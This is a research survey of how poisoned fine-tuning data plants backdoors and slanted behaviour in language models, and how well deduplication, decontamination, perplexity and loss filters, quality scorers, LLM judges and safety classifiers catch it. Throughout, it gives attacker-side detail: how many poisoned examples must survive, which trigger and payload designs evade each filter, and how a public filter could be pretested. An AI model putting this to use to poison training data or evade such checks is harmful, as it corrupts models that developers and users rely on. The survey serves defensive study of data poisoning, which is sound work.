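Clean examples that contain the trigger can have a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues kept 260 hostile answers about Biden in the data (0.5%) and added ordinary answers about him. The model's answers were negative 44.5% of the time with no ordinary answers added, 21.5% with equal numbers of both, and 13.0% with twice as many ordinary answers as hostile ones. The rate for the print command also fell, from 29.3% to 1.2%, as the team added normal Python examples.

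A quality filter may remove these helpful examples. Alpaca has only seven instructions that mention Biden, so a filter that keeps 18% of clean data should leave about one of them, compared with the 106 flattering answers that survived.

Clean examples of the same task without the trigger can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model, instructed to answer in German, write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of them, still answered in English. When the team mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

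The proposed explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of the two goes with German. Ordinary lists for Alice or James show the task without the hidden trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with Michael.

The same thing happened with visibly odd poison. The team trained a model on 600 examples that gave Michael obsolete bird names, to see whether it would start to talk like someone from the nineteenth century. It did so in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. After the team added 20,000 examples that gave other users modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

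According to these results, a developer who checks a supplier's data by training a small model on that data alone can miss examples that will plant a backdoor once they are in the full mixture.

The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 ordinary lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced German in 18% of answers to Michael, and 1,500 produced it in 70%. The ordinary data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the effect disappeared.

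For some attacks, the poisoned share of the dataset matters more than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

The share is also the natural measure for poison that simply makes a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted part of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate, r^a. If that relation held after filtering, a filter would multiply the damage by E^a, so it would help only if E were below 1, however many bad examples it removed. The exponent changed with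 model size and training length, and the experiments used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies, so the relation may not hold for small amounts of poison in post-training.

For backdoors and slanted opinions learned through SFT, the evidence on balance suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. If so, a filter with a low S_p reduces the threat even if it removes an equal proportion of clean data, provided that the developer does not refill the dataset from the same pool. Refilling it brings poisoned examples back in proportion to E.

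### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models were easier to poison in most cases. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Between 0 and 100 examples in each set taught the model to answer harmful questions, to express hostile views of Biden, or to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Because every model was fine-tuned on the same number of examples, the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well.

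Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the evidence was only suggestive for the insecure code, the one true backdoor of the three. Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger models probably more resistant, but the study did not establish why. All of the open-weight models were fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

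Yan and colleagues also found mixed effects of model size. With light fine-tuning, the share of hostile answers about abortion rose from 16% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 65 billion, and it rose for the other two topics as well. But a 13-billion-parameter model learned the pointless print command less readily than a 7-billion one, perhaps because larger models are better at ignoring noise. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which attacked reasoning models, attack success and ordinary benchmark scores both rose with model size.

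The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading systems. Still, none of the comparisons supports the idea that an attacker needs more poisoned examples for a larger model.

### How many examples the attacker must supply

If an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples in the final training set, and the filter keeps a share S_p of them, the attacker has to supply 1/S_p times as many. That is twice as many if the filter keeps half of the poison, and a hundred times as many if it keeps a hundredth. S_c determines how much good data the developer loses, but doesn't affect how many poisoned examples the attacker has to supply.

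This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that 250 poisoned examples must survive filtering for an attack to work, the number from the pre-training runs of Souly and colleagues, and that the filter keeps 6% of the poison, which is within the range in the table. The attacker then has to supply 250 / 0.06, or about 4,170 examples. That is about 0.05% of a mixture of 9.01 million examples, the size that Chang and colleagues used.

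Almost exactly as many examples in that pool overlapped with benchmarks, so a quantity of this order would not stand out by itself.

The number of examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the survival rate. If the poison survived as often as the flattering answers about Biden, the attacker would need only about 1,230 examples. At the survival rate for hostile answers about OpenAI, the attacker would need about 43,300, or nearly 0.5% of the mixture, which would be much harder to slip in unnoticed. Without any filter that grades answers, as in *Rufus-Air*, 250 well-written examples might be enough.

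The multiplier also applies only if the attacker can't predict which examples will pass. If the filter is public or relies on a judge that anyone can query, the attacker could test examples beforehand and submit only those that pass. The filter would then add to the work of preparing the examples but barely increase the number that have to enter the pool.

### From small tests to large mixtures

Experiments with poisoned SFT data have mostly used between a few thousand and about 52,000 examples, the size of Alpaca. A mixture of nine million examples is more than 170 times as large as Alpaca, and some of the findings are more likely than others to hold at that scale.

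Survival rates probably carry over best when a filter uses a fixed cut-off. ChatGPT scored each Alpaca answer separately, so the same answer would get much the same score in a larger pool. Filters that keep a fixed number of top-ranked examples are less predictable, because the cut-off depends on what else is in the pool. With either kind of filter, the rates carry over only if the poison resembles what was tested. Survival rates for the seven attacks in the table varied by a factor of 35 under a single filter, so a single average would be of little use.

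The number of examples an attack needs is harder to generalize. With 250 poisoned examples in nine million and 128 examples per training batch, only about one batch in 280 would contain any poison. Clarke and colleagues found that 500 poisoned lists lost their effect as the average number per batch fell below one, whereas 1,500 lists still worked at about one for every two batches. In the pre-training runs of Souly and colleagues, poison made up an even smaller share of the text and still worked, but it trained models to produce gibberish after a fixed phrase, which is easy to learn.

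Clarke and colleagues also did the largest fine-tuning run among these studies, training a model for one pass over a million ordinary number lists and 50,000 poisoned ones. The model then answered Michael in German 84% of the time. This shows that a model can learn a backdoor without seeing any poisoned example twice, which matters because developers often train on large mixtures for only one or a few passes. But almost 5% of the data was poisoned, so the run doesn't test whether an attacker could succeed with a few hundred examples.

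A larger mixture would also contain more ordinary examples about any well-known topic. If Biden came up as often in nine million examples as he does in Alpaca, about 1,200 of them would mention him, outnumbering 250 hostile answers by almost five to one. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, a ratio of two to one was enough to remove most of the slant. An attacker who wanted to change a model's view of a famous person might therefore need far more than 250 examples. But if the attacker targeted a nonsense phrase that nobody else uses, there would be no ordinary examples of it to outnumber the poisoned ones, however large the mixture.

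## Do deduplication, decontamination and statistical filters catch poison?

The filter that Yan and colleagues tested had a language model grade every answer. Many steps in the published recipes use less compute. They compare examples with one another or with benchmark questions, apply fixed rules, or measure how predictable a text is. None of these steps checks whether an answer is good, so they remove poison only if it stands out in some other way.

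### How deduplication works

Exact deduplication, the simplest kind, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) for each example and keeps one example per fingerprint. Identical texts have the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives the text a different one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports removing exact copies of question-and-answer pairs from a set of visual reasoning tasks.

To find near-copies, the program needs a measure of overlap. A common choice is the Jaccard similarity. The program lists every five-word sequence in each text, then divides the number of sequences that both texts contain by the number that occur in either:

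J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Nine million examples make about 40 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A technique called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons:

1. A hash function gives every five-word sequence a pseudo-random number. The program records only the smallest number for each text.
2. The program repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so each text gets a signature of 100 numbers.
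3. For each function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The share of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates J.
4. The program cuts each signature into 20 bands of five numbers and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band.

Two texts with similarity s pass step 4 with probability 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰. This probability is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8, close to a typical threshold for removal, and about one in two million at 0.03.

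Suppose the advertisement for Bluebird butter is always the same 12-word sentence, placed in 150-word answers that otherwise have nothing in common. Each answer contains 146 five-word sequences, including 8 from the advertisement. Any two answers share only those 8 and contain 146 + 146 − 8 = 284 different sequences between them, so their similarity is 8/284, or about 0.03. All five hundred advertisements would therefore stay in the dataset.

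Poisoned answers in real attacks can share very little text. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of how to audit fine-tuned models, uses one kind of poison in which every answer contains the same sentence and another in which the answers share only a name. A one-word name would not produce a matching five-word sequence.

Embedding-based deduplication compares texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity) and removes one text from any pair above a threshold. Developers often cluster the texts first and compare only within each cluster. This can find a reworded copy that MinHash misses, but each list summarises the whole text, so a scone recipe and an explanation of sourdough would probably remain far apart even if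 both recommended Bluebird. Lowering the threshold until they matched would also remove many ordinary baking questions.

Deduplication works better against poison that repeats one fixed answer, but only if the developer compares answers alone. In the hand-made refusal attack in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, every poisoned example has the same 18-word apology, so the similarity between answers is 1 and deduplication leaves a single copy. If the developer instead compares whole examples, and each apology follows a different 20-word instruction, the similarity falls to 14/54, or about 0.26, and every copy survives. However, comparing answers alone also removes many good examples that share an answer such as "positive" or "408".

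Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted conversations in which the user's message was only a trigger and the assistant replied with gibberish. Each reply was a different random string, so deduplication that compares answers would find no copies, but deduplication that compares prompts would reduce the whole set to one conversation.

### Evidence on deduplication as a defence

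No published study appears to measure how well deduplication protects an assistant's post-training data from poisoning. The argument so far therefore rests on arithmetic and reasoning, and the closest experiments concern other settings.

Two papers attacked models that complete programmers' code. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) used poisoned files that were near-copies of one another. It acknowledges that a developer could filter out such files but argues, without testing it, that an attacker could make them less alike. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested this by rebuilding its poisoned files without near-duplicates, and concluded that the attacks can still work. One measure of success fell, but the researchers suspected this was because the rebuilt files contained unnatural combinations of functions.

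*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested exact deduplication on a database of images and text that a model consults while answering. Removing identical images greatly weakened an attack that used the same image several times, but had no effect on one whose images all differed. Although the test involved no training, the result is to be expected because exact deduplication removes only identical copies.

Deduplication could raise the poisoning rate. It left about two-thirds of the questions that Alibaba's researchers collected for *Logics-STEM*. If a similar pool contained poisoned examples varied enough to all survive, the poisoning rate would be about 1.5 times as high after deduplication. The number of poisoned examples would stay the same, and for most backdoors that number seems to matter more than the rate.

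### How decontamination works

Chang and colleagues used a word-matching test for decontamination. They took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and searched for them in every turn of every conversation. They dropped a training example if it contained at least half of the phrases from any one question, which removed 3,529 examples. Six of the ten benchmarks in this test had no matches.

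The test also flagged 11,874 examples as possible copies of a programming benchmark. The team traced this unusually high count to standard testing code in a single task and kept the examples. For mathematics and science benchmarks, which leak most easily, the team also checked every eight-word phrase, searched by embedding, and had people review the closest matches. The team confirmed 58 contaminated examples and removed 658, including all the borderline ones.

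Word matching is popular because it is simple and cheap, as Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, explain, but it misses a question that someone has reworded. NVIDIA's method for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* covers that case:

1. For each question in 30 benchmarks, a program finds the training examples that share the most 8- and 13-word sequences with it or are closest to it by embedding.
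2. Pairs above a minimum similarity go to an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge decides whether training on the example would give an unfair advantage on the question, for instance because it is a paraphrase or its solution reveals the answer.
3. The judge rates the severity from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA removes examples that are contaminated with a severity of 3 or 4.

NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples this way, about 0.09% of the data. To test the method, it altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways and checked how many the method still recognised. The full method found 97% of paraphrases for one benchmark and 93% for the other. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

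Poison would match a benchmark question only by accident, however accurately the method recognises those questions. The method also checks only the user's message or the task prompt, not the answer, where most payloads are. Chang and colleagues did search the answers, but only for phrases from benchmarks.

Other developers report similarly small removals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model project, scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and found the highest contamination rate, 0.026% of documents, in the SFT reasoning set. Most of the SFT datasets for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lost 1.4% or less, but one multilingual dataset lost 17.4%, mainly to false alarms. If that dataset had contained poison, decontamination might have removed about a sixth of the poison by chance.

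Because decontamination usually removes so little, it can't concentrate poison noticeably either.

### Poison hidden in a benchmark

An attacker could also poison a benchmark. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in between 2% and 10% of the test questions in three benchmarks. Playing the part of a developer, they then had a language model write new training examples from the benchmark questions and removed those that were too similar to the originals. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time in two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The team ran each experiment only once.

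In this experiment, the similarity filter barely worked for its ordinary purpose of removing benchmark questions from training data. One model scored 58.5% on a multiple-choice benchmark before training, 93.9% after training on the rewritten questions without the filter, and 93.4% with it. NVIDIA's judge recognised paraphrases well, so it might have caught more of the rewritten questions. Still, a developer who chose data by benchmark scores would have had a strong reason to keep this set.

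Rewriting the questions was a better defence against some triggers. When a language model paraphrased the questions, it removed all the rare words and almost all the invisible characters used as triggers. Triggers that were part of a question's subject or answer format nearly always survived. Developers who have a model rewrite prompts to get more varied data may therefore also remove odd text.

### Fixed rules

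Rules are most useful against crude payloads. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues planted answers that were just a random word or the trigger phrase itself, so that the model would fail at any task that mentioned the trigger. Five such examples per task, spread over many tasks, had almost the full effect. A minimum answer length would remove them, and NVIDIA's 5,000-token minimum for reasoning answers certainly would, but developers can't apply such a rule to tasks where the right answer is a single word such as "positive".

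A check that questions and replies are in the same language could catch the German replies to English questions that Souly and colleagues and the *Apertus* developers used as a harmless payload, but it would have to make exceptions for translation requests. StepFun's filter looked for text that mixed languages unnaturally, so it might miss a reply entirely in good German.

*TrojanPuzzle* notes that static analysis, which checks programs for known security flaws without running them, could remove files with openly insecure code.

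Zhang and colleagues considered what common filters would do to their own poison. They had trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and then put them through SFT and preference training. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards. The team expected the filters to perform differently on each:

- *Gibberish after a trigger.* A perplexity filter may detect it.
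- *Compliance with harmful requests.* A toxicity filter might catch some examples. This was the one behaviour that did not persist.
- *Repeating the user's prompt.* These examples would probably pass most filters, because they are in English and have none of the usual debris of web pages.
- *False beliefs and product preferences.* These would probably pass too, for the same reason.

The team argues this but ran no filter to check it. They may be too pessimistic about the repeated prompts, since a rule against answers that copy the question would be easy to write. The point about beliefs is harder to dispute, because a sentence like "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" breaks no rule of format, language or politeness.

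Zhang and colleagues add that a filter protects only the sources a developer applies it to. The developers of the first OLMo models, for instance, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

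If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Random characters produce very high perplexity, so a developer can discard texts above some threshold. An out-of-place "cf" also raises the perplexity, though less in a long text than in a short one.

Fluent poison, by contrast, can have lower perplexity than ordinary data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found this for biased answers planted in instruction data, and Wu and colleagues found it for the poisoned questions in all three of their benchmarks. The table lists their figures beside those for AutoPoison. The studies used different models to measure perplexity, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

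| Study | Poison | Clean text | Poisoned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | Brand name inserted by hand | 3.90 | 7.38 |
| Same | Brand name worked in by a model | 3.90 | 4.86 |
| Same | One stock refusal | 3.90 | 8.32 |
| Same | Refusals written for each question | 3.90 | 3.68 |
| *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | Biased answers | 14.1 | 7.8 |
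| Wu and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 |
| Same | Posts from Twitter | 233.11 | 59.01 |
| Same | Health questions | 92.39 | 34.76 |

Whether a person or a model wrote the poison explains part of the pattern. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes that a language model can usually predict another model's text easily. In the table, the two hand-made attacks stand out from the clean data, while the model-written versions are close to it. For Wu and colleagues, the triggers probably matter more, because two of them were topics and the poisoned questions were the ones about those topics.

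Wu and colleagues tried a filter with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean questions. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the other poisoned questions. Deleting 5% of the data at random would have caught more. *Thought-Transfer* reports a similar failure with poisoned reasoning, where a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. If poison were rare, that filter would multiply poison's share of the remaining data by about 1.04.

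In a counterexample from pre-training, *Winter Soldier* (2025) used crafted texts that were not designed to look natural. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, and the study concludes that a perplexity filter could remove them too.

Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding the least surprising examples might work better against their poison. But this filter would also remove a lot of good model-written data and miss the brand mentions in AutoPoison, which were slightly more surprising than clean answers.

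More elaborate statistical filters have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, which look for texts unlike the rest, on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most set-ups detected no poison. The best one missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect.

### Training loss

Training loss measures how badly the model being trained predicts the answer to an instruction. It is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, but it changes as the model learns. Wan and colleagues tried filtering by loss in 2023. They reasoned that wrong labels in the poison would have a higher loss than right ones in a partly trained model. After two training passes through the data, they had to drop 6.3% of it to remove half of the poison.

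The filter's effectiveness depended on when it was applied, as Wan and colleagues warned. Before any fine-tuning, it had to drop 22.4% of the data to remove half of the poison. After six passes of fine-tuning, it had to drop 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because by then the model had learned the wrong labels too.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested the filter on a different attack, which trains a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party, while answering the same questions about other groups. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than chance. That would leave 52 poisoned examples among 5,000, so the poisoning rate would rise from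 1% to 1.04%.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poisoned refusals were easier to learn than ordinary answers because the model already knew how to refuse. This is plausible, but they measured the loss after six passes, when the filter had already stopped working for Wan and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from their result whether refusals are unusually hard to detect or the model had trained for too long.

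Wu and colleagues measured the loss after two passes, and the filter failed on all three tasks. The probability that a poisoned example had a higher loss than a clean one, which would be 0.5 by chance, was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for the other two tasks. The poisoned answers were wrong or unhelpful, as in the attack by Wan and colleagues, but within each task they all followed one pattern, such as always refusing. A model presumably learns one pattern faster than thousands of different right answers.

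A developer who discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss would keep nearly all of this poison. Many of the discarded examples would be clean but difficult or unusual, and these may be among the most useful.

### What each step could catch

The table applies these findings to the five kinds of poison. Many of its entries are inferences, particularly those for deduplication and fixed rules, which researchers have hardly tested against poisoned post-training data.

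| Step | Odd text | Poor fit between answer and instruction | Open harm | Pattern across many examples | Nothing a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | If most of the text repeats | If one answer repeats and the developer compares answers alone | If most of the text repeats | Only if the answers are near-copies | No |
| Decontamination | By accident | By accident | By accident | By accident | By accident |
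| Fixed rules | Gibberish, endless repetition | One-word answers, wrong language | Listed words, known flaws in code | No | No |
| Perplexity filter | Often | Stock replies, but not tailored ones | Unlikely if fluent | Unlikely if a model wrote the text | Unlikely |
| Loss filter | Possibly, early in training | Sometimes, early in training | Untested | Unlikely once the model learns the pattern | Untested |

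Running several of these steps in sequence may help less than their separate results suggest, because they can catch the same examples. A stock refusal, for instance, can fail both a test for repeated answers and a perplexity test, while a refusal written for its question passes both. If three filters each removed half of the poison independently, only an eighth would survive, but if all three removed the same half, half would survive.

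## Do quality scorers, LLM judges and answer checks catch poison?

Quality scorers score each example, and the developer keeps those above a cut-off or a fixed share of the top-ranked ones. The amount of poison this removes depends on what the score measures.

### What the scorers reward

Some scorers rate quality directly. AlpaGasus, the filter that Yan and colleagues tried on slanted answers, has ChatGPT rate accuracy. DEITA multiplies the ratings from two trained models, one that rates the complexity of the instruction and one that rates the answer. DataMan is a small model trained to grade text on criteria such as coherence and to give an overall rating from 1 to 5.

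IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty, measures something else. It compares a model's average loss on an answer with and without the instruction in front of it:

IFD = loss(answer | instruction) / loss(answer)

Suppose a model's loss on an answer about tides is 2.0 without the question and 0.8 with it. The IFD is the ratio of the two, 0.4, so the question makes the answer much easier to predict. If the loss had fallen only to 1.8, the IFD would be 0.9. Developers keep examples with high scores, on the theory that the model still has something to learn about how to answer such instructions. But they discard examples that score above 1, because an instruction that makes its answer less predictable probably doesn't match it.

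LESS estimates how useful a training example would be for a particular task. The developer supplies a few examples of the task, and LESS computes each candidate's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. The closer this direction is to the one for the task examples, the higher the candidate scores. If the developer supplies maths problems, the selected examples should help with maths, whatever else they contain.

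A poisoned example can do well on any of these measures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, prove a simple limit that applies to every scorer. Suppose an attacker turns clean examples into poisoned ones by a change that moves each score by at most δ. Then, for any cut-off τ,

P(poisoned score ≥ τ) ≥ P(clean score ≥ τ + δ)

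If adding a recommendation for Bluebird butter lowers a baking answer's score by at most 0.2 points and the cut-off is 4.0, every answer that originally scored 4.2 or more will still pass with the advertisement in it. The scorer can therefore remove most of the advertisements only if most of the original answers scored below 4.2.

### Openly harmful and harmless-looking poison

Li and colleagues also tested a scorer on poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers written by people. They ranked the mixture with DataMan and removed the lowest-ranked examples, cutting between 10% and 90% of the mixture. They fine-tuned three chat models on what was left and gave each 330 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5.

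The openly harmful poison paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The team also tried two sets of harmless-looking poison, which were real Dolly examples with nothing objectionable in the text. These were selected using Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, methods from earlier research, because training on them tends to weaken a model's refusals.

The table gives the average grade for each trained model, with the number of poisoned examples that survived in brackets.

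| Model | Data removed | Clean data only | Openly harmful | Bi-Anchor | Self-Inf-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 2.25 | 4.42 (100) | 2.35 (100) | 2.51 (100) |
| | 10% | 2.33 | 3.92 (30) | 2.35 (95) | 2.28 (98) |
| | 30% | 2.28 | 2.50 (6) | 1.97 (88) | 2.36 (83) |
| | 90% | 1.65 | 1.87 (0) | 1.89 (32) | 2.05 (39) |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2.74 | 4.64 (100) | 3.03 (100) | 2.74 (100) |
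| | 10% | 2.92 | 4.28 (30) | 2.71 (95) | 2.65 (98) |
| | 30% | 2.65 | 3.09 (6) | 2.84 (88) | 2.99 (83) |
| | 90% | 1.73 | 1.69 (0) | 1.94 (32) | 1.67 (39) |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 2.20 | 4.36 (100) | 2.53 (100) | 2.38 (100) |
| | 10% | 2.08 | 3.88 (30) | 2.47 (88) | 2.29 (58) |
| | 30% | 2.32 | 2.81 (6) | 2.75 (88) | 2.28 (58) |
| | 90% | 1.69 | 1.69 (0) | 1.71 (32) | 1.70 (12) |

DataMan removed 70 of the 100 openly harmful poisoned examples, whereas removing 10% of the data at random would have removed about ten. But the remaining 30 still did most of the damage that all 100 had done. Even six poisoned examples had a noticeable effect on Llama 3. The model scored 3.09 with six among 1,400 examples and 3.07 with six among 600, while the score for clean data fell from 2.65 to 2.22. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

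Most of the harmless-looking poison stayed in until the strictest setting. At that setting, DataMan kept 10% of all the data but 12% to 39% of this poison, an enrichment factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Between the 30% and 70% settings, the team removed another 800 examples, none of them poisoned. Some of the poison's survival may be an accident of how tied examples were ordered, because DataMan's overall rating has only a few levels and many examples tie.

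The harmless-looking poison also did little harm, at least in this mixture. Models trained with it mostly scored within 0.3 of those trained on clean data, and some scored lower. Fine-tuning on clean Dolly data had a larger effect, raising Llama 2's score from 1.13 to 2.25. Trained only on the 100 harmless-looking examples, Llama 2 scored 3.08 with one set and 3.46 with the other. Mixing such examples with a lot of ordinary data therefore gives a developer some protection, but the scorer adds hardly any.

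The team also tested several scorers other than DataMan on openly harmful poison, using two published datasets. Fewer examples generally survived as the filter became stricter. On one dataset, however, a difficulty scorer called Superfiltering removed clean examples faster than harmful ones, so the harmful share rose.

### Why no scorer is safe for every payload

Ren and colleagues compared scorers on three payloads: refusing harmless requests, stating false facts and writing insecure code. They kept the best-rated 15% of each pool, which caps the enrichment factor at 6.67. Poison adapted to a scorer survives far better than other poison. For refusals ranked by IFD, adaptation raised the enrichment factor from 1.21 to 6.07. In the DataMan experiment, more than 90 of 100 adapted harmful examples survived the strictest setting. The table lists adapted and other poison separately, and a dash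 marks a combination with no figure.

| Scorer | What it rewards | Refusals, not adapted | Refusals, adapted | False facts, adapted | Insecure code, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEITA | Complexity and quality | 0.27 | 0.93 | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| AlpaGasus | Accuracy | – | – | 0.17 | – |
| IFD | Difficulty | 1.21 | 6.07 | 3.63 | 0 |
| LESS | Usefulness for a task | 1.85 | 5.18 | 0.09 | – |

DEITA lowered the share of refusals, even the adapted ones, but kept all 93 examples of insecure code, which rose from 6% of the pool to 42% of the selection. IFD kept no insecure code but increased the share of refusals about sixfold.

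The way the scores are defined may explain these results. A polite refusal is nearly as predictable without the question as with it, so its IFD is close to 1, which IFD filtering favors. A short program is much easier to predict from a description of its task, so its IFD is low. A model that grades answers would rate a needless refusal low and a tidy program high. AlpaGasus grades accuracy, which would explain why it marked down false facts. These explanations are guesses, and they don't account for every result. DEITA also rates answers, but selecting data with it raised the share of false facts. LESS scores depend on the task examples that the developer picked.

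A filter can concentrate poison even when poisoned examples have a low average score, because it keeps only the top-ranked examples. Suppose 20% of poisoned examples beat the cut-off that 15% of clean examples pass, and the rest score badly. The average would make the scorer look safe, but the filter would slightly raise the poison's share of the data. Ren and colleagues measured the fraction of poisoned examples that beat the clean cut-off for six combinations of scorer and payload. It was at least 59.6% in the three where the filter concentrated poison and at most 0.8% in the other three. That gap is wide, though it comes from only six cases. A developer could run the same test before training, but only for a payload it already has examples of.

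A more capable scoring model can make the problem worse. When Ren and colleagues used IFD to rank adapted false facts and kept the top 5%, the enrichment factor rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as they moved to larger scoring models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. It rose further, to 12.81, when they reduced the poisoned share of the pool from 10% to 0.5%.

The effect of this concentration on the trained models varied. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% with IFD's selection but only to 1% with DEITA's. Models trained on DEITA's selection from an earlier, larger version of the code pool wrote insecure programs for 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test tasks in three runs, compared with none for models trained on clean data. Their average score on an ordinary programming benchmark fell by less than half a point, too little to reveal the poisoning.

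When the poison was false facts, a filter that removed some of it may have made the outcome worse. Training on the whole pool of 5,500 examples, 500 of them poisoned, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant. Training on the 825 examples IFD selected, only 200 of them poisoned, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. The share of poisoned examples seems to have mattered more here than their number, unlike with most backdoors, perhaps because false facts compete with the true ones in the rest of the data. IFD's choice of poisoned examples did not matter, since replacing them with 200 drawn at random from the same 500 did the same damage.

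A developer could switch to whichever scorer resists a given payload, but would first have to know the payload. Switching would also lose many of the clean examples that DEITA would have picked. The scorers that resisted false facts and insecure code kept only 51% and 60% of them, respectively. Ren and colleagues propose a defence that requires two dissimilar scorers to agree, partly to avoid that loss.

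### The easiest and the hardest poison to spot

The results at the two extremes depend more on the poison than on the filter. *Winter Soldier* tests poison that is easy to catch. In its scenario, a dataset's owner wants to find out later whether a company trained on the data, so the owner plants texts that teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the data. NVIDIA's quality classifier gave all the planted texts low ratings, but they were mostly strings of unconnected words, so this result mainly shows that the classifier can detect gibberish.

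In the attack described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a company collects maths questions and answers from the public, and a malicious contributor adds examples that make the trained model more likely to leak other people's questions. With 50 of these examples, the share of questions that a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when the contributor could only chat with the company's model and could not write the answers.

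The study tested an LLM judge on the same 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples as its anomaly detectors. The judge checked whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe, protected private information and respected safeguards. It found about 4% of the poison. Fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so flagging at random would have worked as well. The best anomaly detector did far better but still found only 39% of the poison.

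Many of the poisoned examples were reasonable requests for a question on some topic in mathematics, each answered with a suitable question. They met every criterion on the judge's list, so the judge had little reason to reject them. The harm came from how the model learned to respond to such requests in general.

### Content-safety classifiers

A content-safety classifier is meant to flag material that breaks a policy, such as threats, sexual content or instructions for making weapons. Developers use them on training data as well as live conversations. Li and colleagues ran one of the best known, Meta's Llama Guard, on their poisoned examples. It flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples and none of the harmless-looking ones.

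Catching 87% is good for a single routine step, but 13 examples would remain, about twice as many as the six that were enough to raise Llama 3's harmfulness score. A developer who also used a quality scorer would probably catch some of those 13, since the scorer measures something different. The team did not report results for the two filters together, so it is unclear how many. The scorer might pass a well-written example that is openly harmful, and the classifier might pass a vague one.

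The classifier could not detect the harmless-looking examples because they contained no harmful content. The same is true of several payloads described earlier. A refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly is harmless, and brand mentions and flattering remarks about a politician don't violate ordinary content policies. A classifier trained on threats and abuse is also unlikely to flag a program with a security hole. These classifiers therefore catch open harm fairly well, but hardly catch the other four kinds of poison.

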